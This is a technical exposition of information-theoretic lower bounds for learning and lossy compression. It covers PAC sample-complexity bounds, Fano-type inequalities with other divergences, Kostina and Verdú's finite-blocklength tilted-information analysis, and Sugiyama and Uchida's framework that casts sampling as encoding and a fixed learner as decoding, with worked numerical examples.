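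The upper and lower bounds have the same order when the metric entropy grows as a power of 1/s and the densities lie between two fixed positive constants. For densities on an interval with bounded slope, the entropy grows as 1/s and the squared error shrinks as n^(−2/3), so reducing the squared error a hundredfold takes a thousand times as many samples. If the densities can be zero, the divergence may be infinite. *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions* bases its entropy bounds on the Hellinger distance, which is always finite.

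Yang and Barron point out that their method gives the wrong rate for families with finitely many parameters. With t parameters, both entropies grow as t ln(1/s), so quadrupling the entropy requires raising the radius to the fourth power. Since rₙ² is of order (ln n)/n, the lower bound falls roughly as 1/n⁴, while the true error falls as 1/n. Packing only a small ball, as in the Gaussian example, avoids this problem.

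Metric entropy and the rate-distortion function measure nearly the same thing. They can be compared by using one distance to define the cover, the packing and the loss. Encoding a point by its nearest centre in a cover of radius r takes at most ln N(r) nats and leaves a squared distance of at most r², so R(r²) ≤ ln N(r) under every prior.

The other direction uses a uniform prior on M(s) points with separation s. A reconstruction with mean squared distance s²/8 from the true point is within s/2 of it at least half the time, and whenever it is that close, the reconstruction identifies the true point. Fano's inequality then gives R(s²/8) ≥ ½ ln M(s) − ln 2. Under the hardest prior, the rate-distortion function and metric entropy therefore agree up to constant factors in the entropy and the radius.

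Ten intervals cover every possible bias of a coin to within 0.05, so the covering entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A mean squared error of 0.05² under a uniform prior requires at least 1.58 nats. Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance adds 2.30 nats to both figures. Under a prior that concentrates on a few values, R(D) can be far below the covering entropy, which weights every value equally.

### The PAC lower bound

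For classifiers, the standard worst-case requirement is the PAC criterion. Whatever the input distribution, and whichever classifier in the class is the true one, the learner's error must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With noiseless labels and VC dimension d_vc, the sample complexity is of order

(d_vc + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved the lower bound in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*. Known upper bounds exceeded it by a factor of ln(1/ε) in the first term until Hanneke removed that factor in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015).

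The hard prior uses d_vc inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One input has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d = d_vc − 1 share the remaining 8ε. Fair coin flips decide the labels of these rare inputs. A training set of d/(32ε) samples contains only d/4 draws of rare inputs on average, so the learner often sees no more than half of them. It can only guess the labels of the rest, so its average error is at least 2ε. Since the error never exceeds 8ε, it must be above ε more than one time in seven.

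Ehrenfeucht and colleagues conclude that a learner needs at least (d_vc − 1)/(32ε) samples when ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100. This bound holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power and can use any form of hypothesis. Efficient learners may need many more samples. For example, the VC dimension for disjunctions of k conjunctions over N variables is of order N, but the best efficient algorithm they knew of used about Nᵏ samples.

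The expected error is easier to bound. If each rare input has probability 1/n, the learner never sees it in n samples with probability about 1/e, and then guesses its label wrong half the time. Summed over the d_vc − 1 rare inputs, the expected error is about (d_vc − 1)/(2en). Devroye and Lugosi (1995) quote this result with an extra factor of 1 − 1/n, and improve the constant in the PAC bound from 1/32 to 1/12.

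Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016), in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, derive the PAC lower bound by comparing the information a learner needs with the information each sample provides. Their construction uses d rare inputs with random labels and a total probability of 4ε, so a learner with error ε can get a quarter of the labels wrong. By the rate-distortion function of fair bits, this accuracy requires d(1 − H(1/4)), or about 0.19d, bits. Each sample reveals a rare label with probability 4ε and so provides 4ε bits on average, which means the learner needs at least about 0.047d/ε samples.

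The argument extends to *agnostic* learning, where no classifier has to be perfect and the goal is an error within ε of the best in the class. Noisy labels reduce the information per sample to about 11.5ε² bits, and the sample complexity becomes of order (d_vc + ln(1/δ))/ε². When ε is the expected excess error and d_vc is large, Arunachalam and de Wolf obtain a lower bound of about d_vc/(62ε²), compared with an earlier bound of d_vc/(36ε²) by Audibert. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) notes that choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors attains the optimal order here but not in the noiseless case.

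### The missing confidence term

The information argument gives a bound that grows with d_vc but depends little on δ. With failure probability δ, the requirement is (1 − δ) · 0.19d − H(δ) bits, which approaches 0.19d as δ shrinks.

Arunachalam and de Wolf obtain the ln(1/δ) term from a separate problem with only two hypotheses. The two classifiers disagree on one input, whose probability is just above ε. After n samples, the learner has not seen that input with probability about (1 − ε)ⁿ, and then it can only guess. The learner therefore needs ½(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. For ε = 0.01 and d = 100, the two methods give these lower bounds:

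| Failure probability δ | Average information | Two hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 466 | 390 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 472 | 1,306 |

The bound is weak partly because it assumes that every sample provides as much new information as the first. In the two-hypothesis problem, n samples provide exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ bits, and a learner with failure probability δ needs at least 1 − H(δ) bits. For a failure probability of one in a million, this gives a lower bound of 1,070 samples, compared with the true number of 1,306. But calculating the information exactly would not help in the problem with 100 labels, because a learner that may get a quarter of them wrong never needs more than 19 bits.

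Ma, Verchand and Samworth (2024), in *High-probability minimax lower bounds*, address the issue by bounding a different quantity, the *minimax quantile*, which is the smallest error that a learner can guarantee with probability 1 − δ against every distribution in the class. They adapt Fano's method and Le Cam's method, which compares two hypotheses or groups of hypotheses, to give lower bounds that depend on δ.

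An estimator's expected error can be much smaller than the error it can guarantee with high probability, as a one-dimensional Gaussian mean shows. Suppose the mean is either a or −a. Given n samples of variance 1, any test between the two has an error probability of at least Φ(−a√n) for at least one of them, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An estimate within a of the true mean would have the right sign, so no learner can guarantee a squared error below about 22.6/n with a failure probability of one in a million, even though the sample average has an expected squared error of only 1/n.

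*Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) extends these methods to learners that choose actions as data arrive. It also converts quantile bounds into bounds on expected error. By Markov's inequality, if the error exceeds r with probability δ, its expectation is at least δr. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) adds privacy constraints.

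### Other divergences

Fano's inequality is one of a family of bounds. Chen and colleagues compare the real situation with one in which the data are independent of θ. They then consider only whether the learner's answer is wrong. The probability of a wrong answer is R, the Bayes risk for zero-one loss, in the real situation and at least R₀ in the other. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between these two probabilities is at most the divergence between the full distributions in the two situations.

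The proof works for any prior and every *f-divergence*, including the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence and M equally likely hypotheses, it gives the rate-distortion bound from which Fano's inequality follows. The chi-squared divergence gives the explicit bound R ≥ R₀ − √(R₀(1 − R₀)I_χ²), where I_χ² replaces the mutual information.

For other losses, Chen and colleagues bound the Bayes risk using the largest prior probability that any single guess has loss below t. If this probability is less than ¼e^(−2I), where I is the mutual information, the Bayes risk is at least t/2. With I_χ², the chi-squared analogue of I, the threshold is 1/(4(1 + I_χ²)).

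The choice of divergence matters in one of their examples, a Gaussian mean in d dimensions with noise variance σ² and a uniform prior on a ball of large radius Γ. With covering bounds on the information, the chi-squared version gives a bound of the correct order, dσ². The Kullback–Leibler version gives only d²σ⁴/Γ², which goes to zero as Γ grows.

The bound has the wrong order because of the factor of 2 in e^(−2I), not because of the mutual information itself. The factor doubles the information, and since information here is the logarithm of a ratio of lengths, doubling it squares that ratio. The Shannon lower bound has no such factor and, combined with the same covering bound on the supply, gives about 0.04dσ² for large d. Chen and colleagues also recover the correct order, by dividing the ball into small cubes and bounding the risk in each.

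Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar found in *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* that the choice of measure also affects how a bound changes with n. One of their measures, *maximal leakage*, is the limit of Sibson's α-mutual information as α grows. It depends on the prior only through the set of possible parameters, so one calculation works for many priors. For the coin with a uniform prior, it gives a mean absolute error of at least 0.10/√n, close to the 0.11/√n from the best α. In all their examples, a variant of the *hockey-stick divergence*, which measures how far one distribution exceeds a fixed multiple of another, gave the largest bounds.

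### Average or worst case

A worst-case lower bound can far exceed the error on a fixed distribution, because the hard distribution may change with n. In the PAC proof, the probability of the rare inputs shrinks with the target error. If 100 rare inputs instead share a total probability of 0.08 for every n, the expected error under random labels is 0.04 · 0.9992ⁿ, which is about 0.000013 after 10,000 samples. The worst-case bound (d_vc − 1)/(2en) is 0.0018 for the same number of samples, because it refers to a different input distribution.

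Chen and colleagues raise a similar objection in sparse linear regression, where only a few of many coefficients are nonzero. They argue that the parameters behind the minimax bounds usually have zero probability under any continuous prior. They derive bounds under a natural prior on sparse coefficients, and these match the minimax bounds for one choice of the prior's variance. The match shows that ordinary problems under that prior are about as hard as the worst ones, which the minimax bound alone does not show.

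*Smoothed analysis* lies between worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary picks the parameters, and random noise then shifts them slightly, so the result can't depend on one exceptional point. Chen and colleagues use their bounds to show that an algorithm for learning mixtures of Gaussians has the best possible convergence rate even under such perturbations.

A prior-averaged bound is less informative when rare failures matter or when nobody can justify the prior. If 99% of the prior's weight is on problems that a learner solves immediately, the Bayes risk is at most 1% of the largest possible loss, even if the remaining problems are impossible to learn. A minimax bound restricted to those remaining problems would show that they are hard.

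## The cost of compressing a finite block

R(D) is a lower bound on the rate at every block length, but codes approach it only as the blocks grow. In *Fixed-length lossy compression in the finite blocklength regime*, Kostina and Verdú (2011) calculate how much extra rate a finite block needs.

In the game of storing 100 fair bits in 50, the long-block limit is about 11% errors. A reconstruction of 100 bits is within 11 errors of about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ sequences, so 2⁵⁰ reconstructions cover at most 14% of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. Whatever system the player uses, at least 86% of sequences end up with more than 11 errors. But if the player picks 2⁵⁰ reconstructions at random and always uses the closest one, the chance of more than 13 errors is only about 0.06%.

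For a finite block, a distortion target d also needs an *excess-distortion probability* ε, the highest allowed probability that the block's distortion exceeds d. R(k, d, ε) is the lowest rate, (log M)/k, at which some code for blocks of k symbols keeps this probability at or below ε. For independent, identically distributed symbols and any fixed ε between 0 and 1, this rate approaches R(d) as k grows.

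The earlier bounds on learning limited the average distortion instead. Under that criterion, compressing a block of length k requires extra rate of order (log k)/k. Limiting the distortion of individual blocks usually requires more, of order 1/√k, because some blocks are harder to describe than others.

### Tilted information

The difficulty of a source symbol x is its *tilted information*, the number of nats needed to describe x to within distortion d. Its definition uses the optimal scheme behind R(d), the one with the least mutual information. Let Y be a reconstruction drawn from that scheme's overall distribution of reconstructions, independently of x. Let λ = −R′(d) be the number of extra nats needed per unit of reduction in d, and let dist(x, y) be the distortion between x and y. Then

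j(x, d) = −ln E[exp(λ(d − dist(x, Y)))].

The exponential is at least 1 whenever Y is within distortion d of x, so the probability of that event is at most exp(−j(x, d)). Finding such a Y by random draws therefore takes on the order of exp(j(x, d)) draws or more. Identifying one item in a list of that length takes j(x, d) nats.

Tilted information can also be written as

j(x, d) = i(x; y) + λ(dist(x, y) − d).

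Here i(x; y) is the *information density*, the logarithm of the ratio of the conditional probability of y given x to the overall probability of y. Its average is the mutual information. The term with λ is positive when the distortion between x and y exceeds the target d, and negative when it is below d. Since the optimal scheme has average distortion d, this term averages to zero, and the mean of j(X, d) is R(d).

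For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.4 and a target of d = 0.11, λ is 3.02 bits. A head reproduced correctly has an information density of 1.15 bits, and subtracting 0.33 because its distortion is below the target gives 0.82 bits. A head reproduced as a tail has a density of −1.86 bits, and adding 2.68 because its distortion is above the target also gives 0.82. Both calculations give 0.24 bits for a tail, which takes fewer bits to describe than a head because it is more likely.

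The agreement between the two calculations is a general property of the optimal scheme. For a given source symbol, the two terms have the same sum for every reconstruction y the scheme uses, so tilted information depends only on the source symbol. If the decoder isn't optimal, the sum generally varies with y. Sugiyama and Uchida fix the learner in advance, so they let their version depend on both the training data and the hypothesis.

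### A lower bound for a single block

Every code with M codewords and excess-distortion probability ε satisfies

ε ≥ sup over γ > 0 of { P[j(X, d) ≥ ln M + γ] − e^(−γ) }.

If many source outcomes need well over the ln M nats available, the code must often fail. For example, if 5% of outcomes need at least 4.6 nats more than the code provides, the code exceeds the target distortion with probability at least 0.05 − e^(−4.6), or about 4%.

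The proof relies on one more property of the optimal scheme. For every possible reconstruction y,

E[exp(j(X, d) + λ(d − dist(X, y)))] ≤ 1.

If this average exceeded 1 for some y, using that y more often would give a cheaper scheme, which contradicts optimality. The argument then has three steps:

1. Call an outcome x hard if j(x, d) ≥ ln M + γ. A hard outcome ends up either with distortion above d, which has probability at most ε, or with distortion at most d.
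2. Take one codeword, with reconstruction y. For any hard x within distortion d of y, both j(x, d) − ln M − γ and λ(d − dist(x, y)) are at least zero. Multiplying the probability of x by the exponential of their sum can therefore only increase it. Adding up over x and applying the inequality above shows that the hard outcomes within distortion d of y have total probability at most e^(−γ)/M.
3. There are M codewords, so the hard outcomes that any of them describes well have total probability at most e^(−γ).

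Hence the probability of a hard outcome is at most ε + e^(−γ), as claimed. A randomized code does no better, because its failure probability is an average over deterministic codes.

The bound applies to a single use of a code, where X can be one symbol or a block of symbols that may depend on one another. It needs only mild technical conditions on the source and the distortion measure. While the earlier converse compared two averages, R(D) and ln M, this one compares ln M with the whole distribution of tilted information, so it also accounts for variation in how hard X is to compress.

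### From one block to an expansion in k

If the block consists of k independent symbols from the same source, and its distortion is the average of the symbols' distortions, its tilted information is the sum of the symbols' tilted information. The sum has mean kR(d) and variance kV(d), where the *dispersion* V(d) is the variance of j(X, d) for one symbol.

By the central limit theorem, such a sum is approximately Gaussian. The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error of that approximation at every k:

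| P[sum > kR(d) + t√(kV(d))] − Q(t) | ≤ B/√k, for every t.

Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. B is a constant times T/V(d)^(3/2), where T is the average cubed distance of j(X, d) from its mean. T must be finite. For identically distributed terms, the constant can be as small as 0.4784.

To apply the theorem, set γ = ½ ln k, so that e^(−γ) = 1/√k, and consider a code with

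ln M = kR(d) + √(kV(d)) · Q⁻¹(ε + (1 + B)/√k) − ½ ln k.

Q⁻¹ is the inverse of Q, so a standard Gaussian exceeds Q⁻¹(0.01) = 2.33 1% of the time. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the sum is at least ln M + γ with probability at least ε + 1/√k. Subtracting e^(−γ) from this probability leaves at least ε, so by the single-block bound, this code and any smaller one fail with probability at least ε.

The added (1 + B)/√k changes Q⁻¹ by an amount of order 1/√k. Multiplied by √k, this becomes a constant, so its effect on the rate is of order 1/k. The lower bound is therefore R(d) + √(V(d)/k) · Q⁻¹(ε), less a term of order (log k)/k. Kostina and Verdú prove an upper bound of the same form, and together the two give

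R(k, d, ε) = R(d) + √(V(d)/k) · Q⁻¹(ε) + O((log k)/k).

The theorem requires the target distortion d to be above the lowest distortion attainable at any finite rate and below the distortion of the best constant guess. The upper bound also requires the distortion to have a finite ninth moment, which is always true when the distortion is bounded.

The middle term is positive when ε is below one half, zero at one half, and negative above it. It becomes negative because a code that is allowed to fail on most blocks need not represent the harder ones accurately.

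### A biased coin and a Gaussian source

For the coin with p = 0.4 and d = 0.11, the rate-distortion function is H(0.4) − H(0.11) = 0.471 bits. Describing heads takes 0.585 bits more than describing tails, so the dispersion is 0.4 · 0.6 · 0.585², or 0.082 squared bits. With k = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the middle term is √(0.082/1000) · 2.33 = 0.021 bits. The approximate rate is 0.492 bits per flip, or 492 bits for the block.

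Kostina and Verdú also give bounds that one can evaluate directly for this coin, and these show how good the approximation is.

| For 1,000 flips, with ε = 0.01 | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rate-distortion limit, kR(d) | 471 |
| Lower bound from the Berry–Esseen argument, with all constants | 480 |
| Single-block lower bound, with the best γ | 483 |
| Lower bound from counting sequences | 489 |
| Approximation without the (log k)/k term | 492 |
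| Sufficient for a random code | 497 |

The counting bound works like the one for 100 fair bits. Any set of blocks with total probability 99% contains at least about 2⁹⁸⁵ sequences, and each reconstruction covers only about 2⁴⁹⁵·⁵ of them. The true minimum therefore lies between 489 and 497 bits.

The approximate figure of 492 is reliable here because the directly computed bounds lie close to it on both sides. The Berry–Esseen theorem alone wouldn't justify it, because for this coin the theorem's error term at k = 1,000 is 0.016, which is larger than the failure probability of 0.01 it is meant to help calculate.

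Ingber and Kochman (2011), in *The Dispersion of Lossy Source Coding*, independently derived the same expansion for sources with finitely many symbols. They group blocks by how often each symbol appears and attribute failures to blocks that are "too rich" for the rate, which for the coin are blocks with too many heads. About 99% of blocks have at most 436 heads, and a typical block from a coin of bias 0.436 needs 488 bits, slightly less than the approximation.

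The Gaussian source has a larger penalty. For a number x drawn with mean 0 and variance σ²,

j(x, d) = ½ ln(σ²/d) + ½(x²/σ² − 1) nats.

Only the second term varies from one number to the next. The variance of x²/σ² is 2, so the dispersion is ½ for every target d below σ². At k = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the penalty is √(1/2000) · 2.33 = 0.052 nats per number, or 0.075 bits per number. For a target of σ²/4, where R(d) is 1 bit, the approximate rate is 1.075 bits per number.

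A geometric argument confirms this. The smallest region that contains 99% of Gaussian blocks is a 1,000-dimensional ball, which the code must cover with smaller balls of radius √(kd). The number of smaller balls is at least the ratio of the large ball's volume to a small ball's volume, so the rate is at least 0.073 bits above R(d).

Solving the expansion for k shows how long a block must be. To get within a fraction η of R(d), one needs roughly

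k ≈ (V(d)/R(d)²) · (Q⁻¹(ε)/η)².

At ε = 0.01, the coin needs about 200 flips to get within 10% and about 20,000 to get within 1%.

A fair coin has zero dispersion, because heads and tails are equally hard to describe. This leaves only the (log k)/k term, which equals ½(log k)/k up to an error of order 1/k.

### Codes that match the lower bound

The upper bound comes from random codes, which encode each block as the closest of M reconstructions drawn from the optimal distribution. If a block has probability q of lying within distortion d of a random reconstruction, the code fails on that block with probability (1 − q)^M, which is at most e^(−Mq). The code therefore almost always succeeds on the block once M is somewhat larger than 1/q, and almost always fails if M is much smaller. For most blocks, −ln q is the block's tilted information plus a term of order log k, so failures come almost entirely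 from blocks whose tilted information exceeds ln M. These blocks also cause the failures in the lower bound.

The upper and lower bounds therefore agree on both R(d) and the 1/√k term, so to this order the coin's extra 0.021 bits is unavoidable at this block length. As with Shannon's theorem, though, only the lower bound carries over to learning from random samples.

The logarithmic term took longer to settle. For sources and reconstructions with finitely many symbols, Tan (2026), in *Third-Order Asymptotics for Fixed-Length Lossy Compression of Discrete Memoryless Sources*, proves that

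ln M = kR(d) + √(kV(d)) · Q⁻¹(ε) + ½ ln k + O(1)

for the smallest possible code. Two papers by Moulin in 2017 had stated nearly the same result, but Tan gives counterexamples to estimates on which both proofs rely. At k = 1,000 the extra term is about 5 bits, which would raise the coin's estimate from 492 to 497 before the unknown constant.

Tan traces the term to the probability that a random reconstruction matches a block. Nearly all reconstructions that meet the target have a total distortion in a window just below kd. The window is narrow enough to multiply the probability of a match by about 1/√k, so the code needs about √k times as many reconstructions. In almost-lossless compression, where d = 0, the term has the opposite sign because the code lists the most probable blocks, and the same factor of 1/√k shortens the list.

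### When the encoder sees only a corrupted source

In *Nonasymptotic noisy lossy source coding*, Kostina and Verdú (2014) analyse a problem closer to learning from random samples. A source emits S, the encoder receives a corrupted version X, and the decoder produces a reconstruction Z from the codeword. Distortion is still measured against S. Photographs with sensor noise are one of their examples.

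For very long blocks, the noisy problem reduces to an ordinary compression problem in which X is the source and the distortion is averaged over S given X. Dobrushin and Tsybakov showed that the two problems have the same rate-distortion function.

Finite blocks break the equivalence, because the actual distortion varies around that average. The noisy tilted information is

j(s, x, z, d) = i(x; z) + λ(dist(s, z) − d),

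and it depends on the original symbol, the observation and the reconstruction. Its variance, the noisy dispersion, is

V_noisy(d) = V(d) + λ² · Var[dist(S, Z) | X, Z].

V(d) is the dispersion of the substitute problem. The added term is λ² times the average conditional variance of the distortion given X and Z.

In their example, the encoder receives fair coin flips with 10% erased, and the target error rate is 10%. In a block of 1,000 flips, about 100 are missing. The decoder can only guess these and gets about 50 wrong, which leaves 50 of the 100 allowed errors for the 900 visible flips. The substitute problem counts each missing flip as exactly half an error. In the real problem, the number of wrong guesses varies, with a standard deviation of 5. If 60 guesses are wrong, only 40 errors are left for the visible flips. The encoder can't predict when this will happen, so it has to describe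 every block more accurately to keep failures rare.

The randomness of the guesses accounts for almost four fifths of the noisy dispersion here. Kostina and Verdú report that the penalty at k = 1,000 is 9% of R(d) for the noisy problem and 4% for the substitute problem. These percentages are consistent with a failure probability of 1%, but the one given for their plotted example is 10%. At 10%, the 1/√k term is about 5% of R(d) for the noisy problem and 2% for the substitute problem.

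A similar proof gives a single-block lower bound for the noisy problem. Since the noisy tilted information depends on z, the probability of a hard outcome depends on how the code chooses z. To cover every code, Kostina and Verdú take the lowest value of the bound over all ways of choosing z from x. The resulting expansion in k assumes finite alphabets. *On the Second-Order Achievabilities of Indirect Quadratic Lossy Source Coding* (2024) extends the achievability side to squared error, where the noisy dispersion again appears in the bound on the 1/√k term.

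Wolf and Ziv showed that, for noisy coding under squared error, the lowest average distortion with M codewords is the error of the best estimate of S from X plus the error from compressing that estimate into M codewords. If S is an unknown parameter and X is a training set, the estimation error is the Bayes risk. For the earlier Gaussian mean with 99 samples, the Bayes risk is 0.01. Storing the estimate in a single bit adds 0.36, and this added error vanishes as M grows.

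In noisy coding, the rate R(d) measures the size of the codeword produced after the data arrive, but a learner can usually store its estimate precisely, so its error comes mainly from the random data. The 1/√k expansion also assumes a block of k independent source symbols, each with its own noisy observation. An ordinary learning problem has only one unknown distribution, however many samples the learner receives, so applying the expansion to learning requires deciding what the k symbols are.

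## Sampling as encoder, a fixed learner as decoder

Sugiyama and Uchida obtain a block of k symbols from a single learning problem by dividing the input space. In their February 2026 construction, the source symbols are randomly drawn regions of that space. The encoder is any rule for picking training samples from those regions, and the decoder is one fixed learning algorithm. Unlike the Bayesian bounds, which apply to the best possible algorithm, their lower bounds apply to this fixed one.

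### Regions as source symbols

Let W be the index of a region. Sugiyama and Uchida write the distribution of inputs as a mixture,

P(x) = ∑ P_W(w) · P(x | w), summed over the regions w.

Every input distribution has this form, because one can always cut the input space into cells and let P_W(w) be the probability that an input falls in cell w. Drawing a training example then takes two stages. The first picks a region, and the second picks an input from that region together with its label. Sugiyama and Uchida keep the first stage random and allow any sampling strategy in the second:

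1. Chance draws k regions independently from P_W, possibly with repeats.
2. A sampling strategy S, which sees the whole list of regions, returns a dataset T of n labeled samples from them.
3. A fixed algorithm A, which may use random numbers, turns T into a hypothesis h.
4. The distortion is the expected loss of h in each drawn region, averaged over the k draws.

For a learner that predicts probabilities, the loss can be a divergence between the true and predicted distributions.

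For example, suppose inputs are uniform on a square divided into four equal cells, with label 1 in the two upper cells and label 0 in the two lower cells. The algorithm picks one training sample at random and predicts its label everywhere. Suppose k = 3 and the draws are from the upper left, lower right and upper left cells. If the strategy returns one sample from the upper left cell, the hypothesis is "always 1". It is wrong on one of the three draws, so the distortion is 1/3, although its error over the whole square is 1/2.

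The distortion excludes regions that were not drawn, which Sugiyama and Uchida treat as out of distribution. As k grows, the distortion of any fixed hypothesis approaches its ordinary generalization error.

Unlike in the Bayesian bounds, the true labeling rule is fixed. The source is random only in which regions are drawn, so I(W; T) measures how much the data reveal about location. The algorithm must therefore be fixed too. For any single distribution, some algorithm ignores its data and always outputs the correct rule, so no positive lower bound can hold for all algorithms.

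### The rate and the rate-distortion function of one algorithm

With b bits per sample, the rate is bn/k bits per drawn region. Sugiyama and Uchida give the example of an adaptive experiment that collects 50 samples from 100 observable regions, or half a sample per region. If each sample uses 32 bits for the input and one for the label, the rate is 16.5 bits per region.

Ordinary random sampling draws a new region for every sample, so k = n and the rate is b for any n. A fixed lower bound on the rate therefore restricts b but does not directly limit n.

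For a given k, let n*(k, d, ε, A) be the smallest n for which some strategy keeps the probability that distortion exceeds d to at most ε. Sugiyama and Uchida call this the sample complexity of A, though it assumes the best possible choice of samples. The corresponding rate is R(k, d, ε, A) = b·n*/k. R(d, A) is the limit of the minimum rate as k grows, when only the average distortion has to be at most d.

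The counterpart of Shannon's formula involves a single region:

R_W(d, A) = inf I(W; T), over strategies whose average distortion with A is at most d.

The ordinary rate-distortion function allows any reconstruction, but here the learner A is fixed and only the sampling strategy can vary. One can view this as ordinary compression in which the dataset itself is the reconstruction. The distortion between region w and dataset t is then the average error d̄(w, t) that A makes in w after training on t.

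An earlier version of the definition used I(W; h), the mutual information between W and the hypothesis, and *Pool-based Active Learning as Noisy Lossy Compression* (2026) describes the framework in that form. The revised definition with I(W; T) fits the problem better because a strategy controls the dataset but not the randomness A adds afterwards.

On the grid, suppose first that the strategy may take samples from anywhere in the square. The strategy only has to convey the drawn cell's label, a uniformly random bit, for the copying algorithm to answer correctly there. So R_W(d, A) is 1 minus the binary entropy of d, or about half a bit at d = 0.11.

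But Sugiyama and Uchida give probability zero to any dataset that could not come from the drawn region. On a grid, a single sample then identifies its cell, so every strategy has I(W; T) equal to the full entropy of W, 2 bits. R_W therefore stays constant as the allowed error rises, although the theory requires it to have a negative slope. Overlapping regions can avoid this problem, but a partition into cells, Sugiyama and Uchida's general recipe, cannot.

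### Tilted information with a fixed learner

Let S* be a strategy that attains the infimum, and let λ be the negative of the slope of R_W at d. The algorithm-specific tilted information is

j(w, t, h) = i(w; t) + λ(dist(w, h) − d),

where i(w; t) is the information density between region and dataset under S*. Sugiyama and Uchida interpret i(w; t) as the amount of data needed, in bits, and the other term as a surcharge for missing the target error or a discount for beating it. Under S*, the average of j is R_W(d, A).

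In Kostina and Verdú's original theory, tilted information depends on the source symbol alone. How much of that survives follows from the standard form of an optimal strategy, which Sugiyama and Uchida use in an appendix for whole blocks. For one region, S* picks dataset t with probability proportional to P*(t)·exp(−λd̄(w, t)), where P*(t) is the overall probability that S* returns t. Substituting this into the definition gives

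j(w, t, h) = j₀(w) + λ(dist(w, h) − d̄(w, t)),

where j₀(w) depends only on the region. The other term is the difference between the error A makes on this run and its average error after training on the same dataset. It vanishes if A is deterministic. For a randomized algorithm, it averages to zero but varies from run to run.

For the copying algorithm with samples from anywhere and d = 0.11, λ is 2.09 nats and j₀ is 0.35 nats for every cell. The optimal strategy returns only datasets whose samples all have the same label, so the algorithm's random choice makes no difference and j is always 0.35 nats.

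### The assumptions

Apart from independent draws of the regions, the theory assumes the following:

- **Bounded distortion.** Zero-one loss satisfies this. Logarithmic loss does so only if the predicted probabilities stay away from zero.
- **Joint training is no worse than separate training.** In the limit of many regions, one dataset and one hypothesis for all of them must not need a higher rate than a separate dataset and hypothesis for each.
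- **An attainable error.** Some finite distortion must be reachable with a finite amount of information.
- **An optimal strategy.** Some strategy must attain the infimum with average distortion exactly d. Sugiyama and Uchida take this to mean that the sampler can obtain any sample it wants within the drawn region.
- **A target in the interior.** The target d must lie strictly between the lowest attainable distortion and the distortion that needs no information, and ε strictly between 0 and 1.
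- **A finite third moment.** The tilted information must have one, so that the Berry–Esseen theorem applies.

The copying algorithm violates the condition on joint training. It can answer perfectly on one cell at a time, but with many cells at once, any constant answer is wrong on about half of them. Sugiyama and Uchida mention a similar case, in which linear regression on a strongly nonlinear task may do better on separate, nearly linear regions than on all of them together.

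### Proof of the one-shot bound

The central inequality concerns a single use of a strategy. If a strategy returns n samples and the distortion exceeds d with probability at most ε, then

ε ≥ sup over γ > 0 of { P[j(W, T, h) ≥ bn + γ] − e^(−γ) }.

The probability covers the draw of W, the strategy under study and the randomness of A. The proof bounds the probability that j is at least bn + γ:

1. Split this event according to whether the distortion exceeds d. The part with distortion above d has probability at most ε.
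2. The other part is the sum, over regions w, datasets t and hypotheses h with distortion at most d, of P_W(w) · S(t|w) · A(h|t), restricted to the cases where j ≥ bn + γ. Here S(t|w) and A(h|t) are the probabilities with which the strategy picks t and the algorithm outputs h.
3. In those cases exp(j − bn − γ) is at least 1, so multiplying each term by it can only increase the sum.
4. Replace S(t|w) by 1, its largest possible value, and e^(−bn) by the larger number 2^(−bn).
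5. For each remaining h the distortion is at most d, so exp(λ(d − dist(w, h))) is also at least 1. Multiply by it, then extend the sum to all hypotheses. The two terms with λ cancel, and exp(j) becomes exp(i(w; t)).
6. Sum over h. The probabilities A(h|t) add up to 1.
7. Sum over w. The product P_W(w) · exp(i(w; t)) is the conditional probability of region w given dataset t under S*, and these probabilities also add up to 1.
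8. Sum over t. There are 2^(bn) possible datasets, each with weight 2^(−bn), so the total is e^(−γ).

The whole event therefore has probability at most ε + e^(−γ), as claimed. The same proof covers a list of k regions if W stands for the whole list and kλ replaces λ.

The published inequality compares tilted information in nats with a dataset size in bits. The proof would also work with bn·ln 2 in place of bn, which gives a stronger bound.

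Step 7 holds for the joint distribution of W and T under any strategy. The inequality therefore still holds with another reference strategy in place of S*, or with any other nonnegative λ. Optimality matters for interpreting the bound, because it makes R_W(d, A) the average of j under S*.

### The sampler as a teacher

Sugiyama and Uchida compare the optimal sampler to membership query synthesis, a form of active learning in which the learner may ask for the label of any input it constructs. That learner doesn't know the labels in advance, but the optimal strategy S* is tailored to the true labels, the drawn regions and the algorithm. S* is therefore more like a teacher who picks examples knowing how the student learns.

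A lower bound on the number of samples the best teacher needs also holds for active learning and random sampling, because no strategy needs fewer samples than the best teacher. But the bound may be far below what those two methods need. For the threshold on a line, a teacher who knew the answer needed one sample, binary search needed eight and random sampling needed 498.

Step 4 of the proof makes the bound very loose. A teacher can return one particular dataset with certainty, so S(t|w) can equal 1, but under random sampling each dataset is extremely unlikely. The proof also works with a sharper count, which replaces bn with the logarithm of ∑ max S(t|w), where the sum is over datasets and the maximum is over regions. This logarithm is the maximal leakage from W to T, one of the measures that Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar used for Bayes risk. For n random samples from one cell of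 the grid, the leakage is 2 bits for any n, while the published count is 33n bits, nearly all of which describe where in the cell the inputs lie.

The b-bit count also caps the leading term of the bound. If the regions don't overlap, an input determines its region, so the entropy of W is at most b bits, and R_W can't exceed that entropy. The condition bn ≥ k·R_W therefore never requires more than one sample per drawn region, however hard the labels are to learn. On the grid, with samples confined to the drawn regions, it requires 2/33 of a sample per region, which rounds up to seven samples for 100 draws.

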